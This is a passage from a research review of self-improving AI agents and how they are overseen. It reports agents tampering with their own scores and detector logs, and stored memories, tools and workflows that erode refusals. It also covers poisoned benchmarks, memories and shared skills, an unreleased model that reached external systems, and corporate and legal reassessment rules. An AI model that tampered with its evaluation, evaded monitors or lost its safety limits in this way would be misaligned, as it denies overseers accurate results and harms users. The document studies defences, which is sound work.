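On average, such a change would produce 0.63 false findings, more than half the DGM's rate. The true figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering and most real edits don't. But Luna also missed a quarter of the planted cases, so the audit could have over- or underestimated the amount of tampering. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's results by hand, but they knew the correct answers only for the planted edits.

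Luna was less reliable at identifying what was wrong. It found the planted edit and identified the correct role in only 40.2% of cases, and found the edit and identified the correct obligation in 46.0%. Differences between systems in the kinds of tampering are therefore rough estimates. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, and recording accounted for 30% in the DGM.

The Hyperagents figure is surprising because Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator outside the code the system could edit. A likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues classify code by what it does, wherever it is. Hyperagents wrote their own tools for tracking and comparing scores, so a faulty edit to one of those tools could be classified as an evaluation finding. Such an edit could mislead the improver without changing the official score.

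The audit is fairly good evidence that these systems build up faulty or rule-breaking code that their benchmark scores don't reveal. It is much weaker evidence about how often they produce false scores, and it can't show that a model meant to deceive anyone.

### Putting the evaluator out of reach

The most direct defence is to keep the scoring code where the agent can't edit it. Lenat did much the same after one of EURISKO's heuristics gave itself credit for other rules' discoveries. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) lets an agent rewrite its own provisional checks but not the final assessment, which includes the records that determine the result. Those records need protection because the agent that overwrote its accuracy changed only the saved number, not the scoring formula.

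For the shop's agent, a separate program could run the tests on its own copy of the code and save the score where the agent can't write. The two added lines would then change only the agent's copy of the score.

The DGM case shows that the evidence needs protection too. The detector was hidden from the agents, but it relied on markers produced by code they could edit. Xu avoids this in an experiment where models rewrite their own scaffolds. A fixed outer program calls the model, executes its commands and records the whole run. This record doesn't depend on the agent's own logging, even though the agent can rewrite everything else in its scaffold.

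Keeping parts of the system fixed could limit how much it improves, but there is little evidence of this so far. In a preliminary experiment with Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The median test score, averaged over paper review and robot reward design, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with a fixed rule the researchers had designed. None of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers did not try giving the system control of its evaluator.

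Even an evaluator that nobody can edit may measure the wrong thing, such as closed bug reports instead of fixed bugs. Wei and colleagues include this problem in a rule for accepting changes. In terms of success rates, a change is an improvement on the real goal if

$$\text{measured gain} > \text{margin for chance} + 2\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the most that the measured success rate of either version can differ from its true rate. The factor of 2 allows for an evaluator that is too harsh on the old version and too generous to the new one.

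Suppose the shop's agent gains 10 points and the margin for chance is 4. If the evaluator is accurate to within $\eta = 2$ points, the gain needs to exceed 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the change passes. If $\eta = 5$, the gain needs to exceed 14, and the change might have made the agent worse. $\eta$ is hard to find and takes independent evidence, such as people checking a sample of the fixes. The error bound also has to hold for the new version, and a search tends to favour versions that the evaluator overrates.

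Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Xu ran the same system both with its evaluator inside the editable code and with it outside. The case for keeping the evaluator outside that code therefore rests mainly on reasoning. That reasoning is strong for preventing direct edits to a score, but separation doesn't help if the score is badly chosen.

### Hidden tests

The DGM researchers have some evidence that hiding a check helps. They found that agents cheated more often when they could see the functions that detected invented tool use, though they don't report the rates. Agent 114 cheated even though the functions were hidden from it.

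Xu's system adds the reference answers and grading tests to the agent's workspace only after the agent has finished a task, so the agent can't read them while it works. But the improver needs evidence of why earlier attempts failed, so Xu gives it the scores and the grader's explanations from the training tasks. Xu keeps the tasks for the final measurement separate.

Zhang and colleagues also withheld the final test tasks from Hyperagents. They point out that this stops the answers from leaking but doesn't stop the system from gaming the scores that guide its search. A large gap between those scores and the final test result would be a warning sign of gaming, although ordinary overfitting can also cause such a gap.

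### Reviewing changes

People found the DGM's tampering by reading its changes, but a long run can produce more code than they have time to read. Xu used a script to scan the logs of every evaluation for suspicious behaviour. Other agents then checked the cases it flagged, and any evaluation with confirmed cheating would have been scored zero. They confirmed none in the reported results. Xu didn't run a comparison without these safeguards, so it isn't clear whether the safeguards deterred cheating or the models wouldn't have cheated anyway. The scan could also have missed some cases.

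An automatic auditor is cheap enough to read every change. Luna's run through about 1,800 test cases cost $7.90, or less than half a cent per case. But with a detection rate of 75%, it will probably miss some tampering edits over a long run. If a lineage contained four such edits and Luna had an independent 75% chance of catching each, it would catch all four only about 32% of the time.

Wang and colleagues audited the runs after they had finished and didn't test what would happen if an auditor could reject changes during a run. Such an auditor might keep tampering out of later versions, but its false alarms would also block useful edits. It would also become part of the evaluator, so the search could come to favour edits that the auditor tends to miss. It would therefore make sense to have people or a different auditor check the final agent as well.

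### Going back to a clean version

An archive makes it possible to undo a bad change, but removing code that tampers with scores may not repair all the damage. Suppose the shop's agent began overwriting its accuracy score in round 5 and someone notices in round 80. Deleting the two lines responsible would make future scores accurate, but it wouldn't bring back better versions that lost to falsely scored ones, or show which later edits had helped.

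The system could return to round 4 and start again, but it would lose 76 rounds of work. It would take less work to retest the archived versions with a clean evaluator and continue from the best one. This works only if the archive still holds the versions that lost and the evaluator's records are intact.

Wei and colleagues add that recovery must also cover any skills, memories and temporary files that came from the faulty version. Otherwise, a restored agent could load a note that records a harmful edit as a success. They recommend separate authorisation and spending limits for serious actions that restoring files can't undo, such as charging a customer the wrong amount. None of the experiments described here tested whether a system could recover fully after tampering had spread through its lineage.

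## How stored experience, tools and workflows weaken safe behaviour

An agent can become less safe even if nobody tampers with its tests. Most self-improving systems score an agent on how many tasks it finishes. If a change makes it finish more tasks but refuse fewer harmful requests, its score goes up without reflecting the loss in safety.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that produces unintended or harmful behaviour, with or without an attacker. They studied further training of the model and, with the weights fixed, changes to memories, tools and workflows.

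### Memories that make an agent less careful

In the first memory test, a coding agent called SE-Agent, running on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious software. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt, but only 54.4% with them. With the strategies, it successfully produced harmful responses to 33 requests (20.6%), up from one (0.6%), and neither refused nor fulfilled about 40 others.

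The size of the drop is surprising because the strategies came from ordinary bug-fixing. But the test covers one agent and one model, and it can't separate the effect of the strategies from that of a longer prompt.

In a second test, Shao and colleagues studied agents that learn from customer ratings. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a list of past actions, the feedback on them and a new request. In one medical case, the agent only reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. In an average of 71.8% of cases across seven models, the agents chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did so without the past actions and feedback.

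Because the researchers wrote these memories by hand, the 71.8% measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself. A small simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, gives a little evidence on that. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. This suggests that one bad episode can be enough to make an agent behave unsafely.

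### Tools an agent makes and tools it finds

Shao and colleagues tested the risk from saved tools by giving agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write and save a tool. The second carried a security risk, such as unpacking an archive from an untrusted source. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but only the worst model, GPT-4o, reached 76%.

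In just over half of the failures, the saved tool was itself insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent left out a check that the new task needed. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data. When the agent later used the tool on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

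The 65.5% figure doesn't isolate the effect of reusing tools, because language models often write insecure code anyway. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made many of the same mistakes.

Agents were much worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The best of the six models refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused one.

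### A workflow that picks the fullest answer

Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, the tree search over workflows, for 20 rounds on harmless programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B. The starting workflow generated one answer. The best evolved workflow generated three independent answers, then combined them or chose among them. On the 160 requests for malicious software, the refusal rate then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

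The new workflow looks harmless, but its final step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request is often the most harmful one. In one case, it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only simulated the contact.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the three answers are independent, and the last step picks a refusal only if it has no other choice. The workflow then refuses

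$$0.363^3 = 0.048,$$

or 4.8% of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. Real answers to the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, several attempts and a preference for full answers could remove most refusals without making the model any more willing to help with harm. The experiment used only one model, which already complied with most of the requests.

### Newer models and a separate team

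*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of hand-written memories with 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The result held for these models, but the study isn't an independent check because it shares authors and a design with the first one. The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, with ten cases in each area.

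| Area | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in the 40 cases. The other ten models were unsafe in at least nine of the ten service cases.

The problems with tools also persisted in the newer models, which reused their own tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. Liu and colleagues compare these rates with zero before self-improvement, but the comparison means little because an agent with no saved or downloaded tools can't misuse them.

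The best independent evidence comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents gather real experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. With Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from past runs, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, the share GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%. On a second web benchmark, the increases were only two to seven percentage points.

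Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse here too, from 17% to 23% on BrowserART and from 30% to 39% on simulated household tasks. Stored experience can therefore affect the model, despite its perfect result with the hand-written memories.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which writes lessons as the agent works. The rate of harmful actions rose early and stayed above its starting level for every model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may resist the effect better.

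### Why harmless experience has this effect

Shao and colleagues suggest three reasons why safe behaviour weakens. Safety training may be shallow and easy to override, agents may trust their past experience too much, and repeated success may strengthen their focus on finishing tasks.

The third cause has the most support. Suppose the online shop's bug-fixing agent has saved three harmless notes on how to clear out old records quickly. If someone then asks it to erase the records of a disputed payment, the notes explain how to do it but not when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that putting more such items in the prompt made agents less safe, even though each was harmless.

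They also ruled out the simpler explanation that longer prompts make models less safe. They removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful BrowserART tasks that agents carried out.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
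| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

This is good evidence that the content of the lessons matters. A control with unrelated task notes would have made it stronger, because fuller instructions may encourage care regardless of their content.

Some of the decline in safety occurs because experience makes the agent more capable of doing harm, even if it is no more willing to. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which experience had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In some cases, the agent had already been trying to carry out the harmful task and failing, and experience only fixed the format of its output. These cases made up 18% to 39% of the total on household tasks, depending on the model, and 0% to 17% on BrowserART.

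If lessons about getting things done weaken caution, lessons about danger should strengthen it. An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this prediction. For 48 hours, they let agents built on the open-source system OpenClaw use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own standing instructions. They then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks that hide commands in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded with every model, and the number fell from 16 to 10 with the weakest and from one to none with the strongest. This is probably because 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts were about safety.

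Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as a reference and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%. Either the agent's trust in its memories explains only part of the drop in refusals, or one sentence isn't enough to reduce that trust.

None of these experiments directly tests whether safety training is shallow. But because the weights are frozen, the model keeps its ability to refuse, and deleting the memory restores its original behaviour.

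### When an unsafe job becomes a skill

Some users make harmful requests. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent carries out such a request and saves the procedure as a skill. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new project, and the agent sets up the leak again.

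The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence began with nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, alternating in blocks of three, and the agent updated its skills after every block. The sequence ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the skills carried over. The researchers had checked that an agent without the skills handled all the harmless tasks safely, so any harm in the final session had to come through the skills.

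All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into a new session. In 15 combinations, the skills also made the agents better at harmless work, so a developer who looked only at performance would have kept them. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, far more than most agents would meet, and every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The results show that saved skills can carry harm into later sessions, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

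### Tainted benchmarks

An attacker could also target the benchmark that a self-improving agent learns from. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly inserted a flaw into other software and into every new copy of itself. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether coding agents that write their own next versions could spread a flaw in a similar way. They considered an attacker who controls only the benchmark, not the agent or the model.

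Researchers tested SICA, Hyperagents and the DGM with tainted tasks, which an agent could pass only by leaving out a standard security check. They then gave the evolved agents ordinary tasks on which the check would have caused no problem.

SICA and Hyperagents were vulnerable as released. In all five runs, the evolved agents left out the check in all 30 of their solutions to the ordinary tasks, whereas agents evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never left it out. SICA's committee of language models, which reviews each change, approved the harmful ones. In one run, the agent had flagged its new rule as bad security practice, but the committee only asked for simpler wording.

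The DGM didn't turn the unsafe shortcut into a tool, because its instructions for diagnosing failures call for general improvements and discourage fixes for particular tasks. Its designers had wanted to prevent overfitting, and the protection against attack seems to have been accidental. The flaw spread only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote the instructions, and then with only one of three models.

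They then let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions still had the flaw.

| Benchmark for further evolution | DGM (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks written to remove this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

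The flaw lasted because the agents could still pass the clean tests with it. Only the benchmark written with knowledge of the flaw did much to remove it. Even with that benchmark, SICA and the DGM kept some of the harmful code or instructions, while Hyperagents removed them completely.

These demonstrations don't show how common such attacks would be. Several other flaws the researchers tried didn't spread well. Their benchmarks also contained only tainted tasks, so they don't know whether a few bad tasks in a large benchmark would have the same effect.

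### Corrupted memories and shared skills

Corrupting an agent's memory takes less effort than preparing a benchmark, because many agents save what they read. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with clean memories. With corrupted memories and no defences, they gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Text from tools and other agents did more damage than text from users.

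*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attack studies for often giving the attacker direct access to the agent or its memory, which an outsider would rarely have. But some attacks work from outside. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers got both ChatGPT and Claude to store a planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts on the chatbots' public websites.

For a false memory to change what an agent does, the agent must store it, retrieve it later and act on it. Attacks meant to change an agent's actions succeeded at all three steps in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, when the later task was closely related to the planted memory, and in at most 5% when it wasn't. A planted memory is therefore most dangerous for an agent that does the same kind of work every day, as many business agents do.

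*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing protections against hidden instructions only partly cover memory attacks. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues planted 40 harmful items in Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself. All 40 persisted, and the agent's security scanner blocked only one of the attacks.

Skills spread more widely than memories because people share them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 confirmed malicious skills from a snapshot of 98,380 shared skills. One group was responsible for more than half of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after being warned. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 more confirmed cases, including some copies, from a scan of the ClawHub marketplace. The researchers reviewed only some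 of the scan's warnings.

Nobody knows the true share. The 157 confirmed cases set a minimum of about one skill in 630. The marketplaces' own scanners flag between 6% and 46.8% of skills as suspicious, but *Context Matters* (2026) points out that many of these could be false alarms.

### What reduces the harm, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a reminder in the prompt. Telling older models to treat memories only as a reference reduced unsafe responses in the hand-written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. With the 11 newer models, a reminder reduced the average from 66% to 53%, but its effect varied widely by model and task. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, and two other models got worse in sales. Adding a safety reminder to the evolved workflow's final step only lowered harmful responses from 83.1% to 77.5%.

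Reminders work much better for outside code, at least with some models. When Liu and colleagues told agents to treat downloaded code as possibly unsafe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3% of the malicious projects, down from 86%, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 3%, down from 95%. Kimi-K2 still accepted 87%. Evidently, the first two models could recognise the danger but hadn't been looking for it.

Agents can also store examples of refusing. Zhao and colleagues mixed harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful behaviour, even when the agents also remembered carrying out harmful tasks. But agents with memories of refusals also refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

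Screening individual skills seems to have a better balance of benefit and cost. *Practice Makes Unsafe* introduces a method called SafeEvolve, which acts when the agent saves a skill and again when it uses one:

1. A language model reads each new skill and its history, rates the risk and marks the unsafe passages.
2. A second model may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too broad, but it can't add anything.
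3. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk rating.
4. When the agent looks for a skill, the system favours useful, low-risk ones. It retires a skill if harm repeatedly follows its use.

In tests on OpenClaw, this lowered the harm rate in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Performance on harmless tasks stayed within 0.4 points during learning. It fell in the new session, because deleting an unsafe step can also remove something a later task needs. A variant replaces a skill only if the edited version still works on a few harmless tasks. It cut the harm rate by 16.0 points instead of 17.3 and kept performance in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

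Another team, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), also used the name *SafeEvolve*, for a different method that includes safety in the score guiding self-improvement. The system studies an agent's failures and proposes one change at a time to the agent's safety instructions or skills. It keeps a change only if the overall score rises and neither safety nor ordinary performance falls on its internal tests. The full method also trains the model, but the team reports results with frozen weights as well. The table shows how the small model Qwen3.5-4B did on AgentHarm, which includes both harmful requests and similar harmless ones.

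| Version | Harmful score (lower is better) | Harmful requests refused | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| Evolved skills, frozen weights | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| Evolved skills and training | 12.3 | 83.8% | 71.3 |

Evolving only the skills produced about 90% of the reduction in the harmful score, with about half the loss on harmless tasks. Results on other benchmarks varied. With a second small model, Qwen3-4B, evolved skills raised the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks from 43.6 to 50.5 but lowered ordinary performance on one test of hidden instructions from 20% to 15%.

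These tests used harmful requests and hidden instructions, not the slow build-up of ordinary experience, so they don't show whether this second method would prevent misevolution. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem more directly. An outside language model reviewed two self-improving agents at several stages of each cycle, and its comments were passed on to later steps. Safety improved substantially while coding and mathematics performance stayed stable. Reviewing the results of running code was particularly effective, but more frequent reviews brought diminishing benefits.

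## Overseeing systems that change between assessments

A safety assessment describes a system on a particular date. A week later, a self-improving agent may have different tools, memories and instructions, although nobody has trained a new model. The assessment may then no longer describe the agent accurately, even if its findings about the model still hold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but judged that none reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Yet Terra nearly doubled its score on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could change its own memory, skills and tools.

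This shows how much a rated model can gain from memory and tools that it makes for itself. OpenAI's rating could still be right, because skill at visual games is poor evidence of skill at AI research.

Such changes can also happen during ordinary work. Wei and colleagues describe a plug-in that lets OpenAI's coding agent Codex write tools during a task and keep them for later tasks. In a simulated office, the agent made tools for looking up and summarising spreadsheet data. After five tasks, it had used about 110,000 fewer tokens than without the plug-in. An agent like this changes without a new release that would prompt someone to test it again.

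### When companies assess a system again

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out when they test for catastrophic risks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that these frameworks already call for testing with good scaffolds, but that training events, such as the end of a training run, largely determine when the tests happen. It cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the first two only partly support its argument.

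Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two main triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of getting better performance from a model, explicitly including agent scaffolding. Anthropic had originally set this period at three months, but found that this left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

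Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, drops both triggers. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold could lead Anthropic to decide this, but the policy doesn't require a check when the scaffold changes.

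Some of Anthropic's controls operate between reports, including the monitoring of internal use, code review and sandboxing covered in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The policy also commits the company to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, which should include a scaffold edit that removed one of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to requiring a new assessment when a scaffold changes. It applies to any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. It also applies when significant new features make an existing model's safety report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and treats each result as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds keep improving.

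A new tool or memory could therefore require a new assessment at OpenAI even if the model isn't retrained. But the company judges what counts as "substantial" or "significant", and it might never decide that a hundred small edits qualify. The rules may also change soon, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

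The criticism applies better to Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, in which the company aimed to run a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. *Audit the Scaffold* makes the same criticism of version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026.

### How companies define AI self-improvement

The companies' thresholds for AI self-improvement measure how much AI speeds up research, not whether an agent rewrites itself. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would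 halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic clarified in July that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It says the threshold is an attempt to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

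An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can rewrite its scaffold many times without coming near either threshold. That is reasonable if the concern is an intelligence explosion, but the thresholds aren't designed to detect an agent losing its safety rules, which can happen without it getting any better at research. Liu and colleagues' broader risk framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes misevolution under "uncontrolled AI R&D", so an agent's growing memory and tools count as a frontier risk in themselves.

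The research thresholds may soon matter more. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), OpenAI says it plans to build an automated AI researcher and find ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement loop.

### What the laws count

Laws on frontier AI mostly define which models they cover by training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. California's compute total includes the original training, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" to the model, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025).

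Rewriting a scaffold uses no training compute, so a model trained with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would stay below California's threshold however many tools it wrote for itself. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and could recommend a different measure.

The law also has to specify when the developer of an already covered model must report again. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It lets large developers decide what counts as substantial, provided they explain their method in a published framework. OpenAI's published framework is its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

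EU rules cover scaffolds more directly. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the AI Act will require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to the AI system, which includes more than the model. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. Among these company and legal rules, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk is the most explicit about scaffold changes. It lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require an updated safety report.

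Another gap is that SB 53 applies to companies that develop frontier models, not to businesses that build agents on someone else's model. If the online shop's bug-fixing agent rewrote its own scaffold, the law would not require the shop to report the change, and the model's developer might never see the new scaffold.

### Are scaffold changes easier to oversee than weight changes?

The main advantage of a scaffold is that people can read it and compare versions. Wei and colleagues point out that explaining why two trained versions of a model behave differently can take further controlled experiments. The DGM gives some evidence for this advantage, because its researchers traced a false perfect score to the edit that removed the detector's markers.

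Changes to a scaffold are also easier to undo in some ways than changes to weights. Someone can often delete a single note or tool, provided that later edits don't depend on it, but it is much harder to remove one training update while keeping all the later ones. Lin and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that an agent can reverse a change to text, whereas nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights. A developer that keeps a copy of the old weights can restore the old model exactly.

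Reviewers can approve harmful edits even when the edits are readable. In the experiments with tainted benchmarks, SICA's committee of language models approved edits that removed a security check. The volume of edits also makes review harder, since an agent could edit its scaffold several times a day, while a developer might train a few new versions of a model in a year.

A change in one component's output can also cause faults in parts that nobody edited, as Wei and colleagues note. Suppose the shop's agent speeds up its search tool by ignoring files older than a year. If the agent also uses that tool to find the tests it should run, it will skip tests older than a year. Someone who reads only the edit to the search tool could easily miss this.

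Small losses can also add up. If the shop allows each weekly change to lower a safety score by up to one point, the score could fall by 52 points in a year without any change breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one would reveal the decline.

Text is easy to copy, which is useful for review but also helps harmful changes spread. The DGM's best agent worked with models other than the one it evolved on, and people already share skills between products. The companies' security rules focus on preventing theft of weights. Someone who copied a dangerous scaffold could run it on a freely available model without stealing any weights, though a weaker model might not make full use of it.

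Lin and colleagues argue that dangerous tools can be hard to remove once they prove useful, because their usefulness favours keeping them in every later version. They sort attacks on self-evolving agents into 25 types and rate 17 as having no effective defence. These ratings are judgements, not measured success rates, and the types include attacks on training as well as on scaffolds.

Restoring an old scaffold also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending customer records to an outside address. One scaffold edit is probably easier to oversee than one weight update, but that advantage could disappear over a long series of edits that nobody reads closely.

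### How a scaffold change could raise catastrophic risk

A new scaffold could give a model a dangerous ability, and OpenAI's thresholds account for this. In biology, a model is at the Critical level if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full process of making a biological threat without human help. In cybersecurity, one of the tests for the Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented model".

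OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) puts its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, "with the right tools and access". The danger therefore depends partly on what the scaffold provides.

There is good evidence that scaffolds can produce large gains, though on harmless work. On a spreadsheet benchmark that Wei and colleagues discuss, an improved scaffold and skill raised the score of the small model GPT-5.4-nano from 29.9% to 77.6%. The larger GPT-5.5 reached 76.2% when another method improved only its skills. With the better scaffold and a skill, GPT-5.5 scored 85.8%, so the model still mattered. The methods may have differed in cost. But an assessor who tested both models with their original scaffolds would have seen scores below 40% and badly underestimated what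 either could do.

The other way to raise the risk is to remove a safeguard. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer might argue that a misaligned model can't cause severe harm because its permissions are restricted or because it can't keep acting for long enough. That argument may fail if the agent gains network access or lasting memory, even though the model is the same.

eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

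In experiments, scaffold changes have raised agents' ability, removed limits on model calls and made agents refuse fewer harmful requests. None of the experiments described here showed an agent reaching a catastrophic level of risk by rewriting its scaffold. The case for that danger combines these smaller results with the companies' own accounts of what capable models could do with the right tools. *Audit the Scaffold* adds the argument that frozen weights guarantee only that self-improvement will eventually reach a ceiling, which could be high.

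### Four ways to govern changes

The main proposals would catch different problems. The table shows how each might apply to the shop's agent.

| Proposal | Example | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log every change | The shop can trace a faulty refund to last Tuesday's edit | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |
| Reassess after certain changes | A new payment tool triggers a safety test | Many small edits that never trigger a test |
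| Limit what the agent may edit | The agent can't change its tests or its rule about customer records | A harmful tool built from parts it may edit |
| Require permission for new powers | The agent can write a refund script but can't issue refunds until a person approves | Misuse of powers that it already has |

Logging takes the fewest resources and makes the other three measures easier to enforce. For the stage when AI can automate research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. A self-improving agent's log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, and should record which earlier version each change came from.

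*Audit the Scaffold* proposes deciding when to reassess an agent by watching whether it is expanding its own scaffold. An agent that retries tasks with the same tools would need less attention than one that writes new tools or changes how it divides up work. The paper acknowledges that this would cause false alarms, because a larger scaffold doesn't always bring faster improvement. Triggers for reassessment could include a new type of tool, network access, lasting memory and any edit to a safety rule. They should also include a date or a total number of edits, so that small changes can't accumulate indefinitely without a reassessment.

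Testing every edit properly would be very expensive. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting changes that uses a new set of tasks in each round. The measured improvement must be larger than

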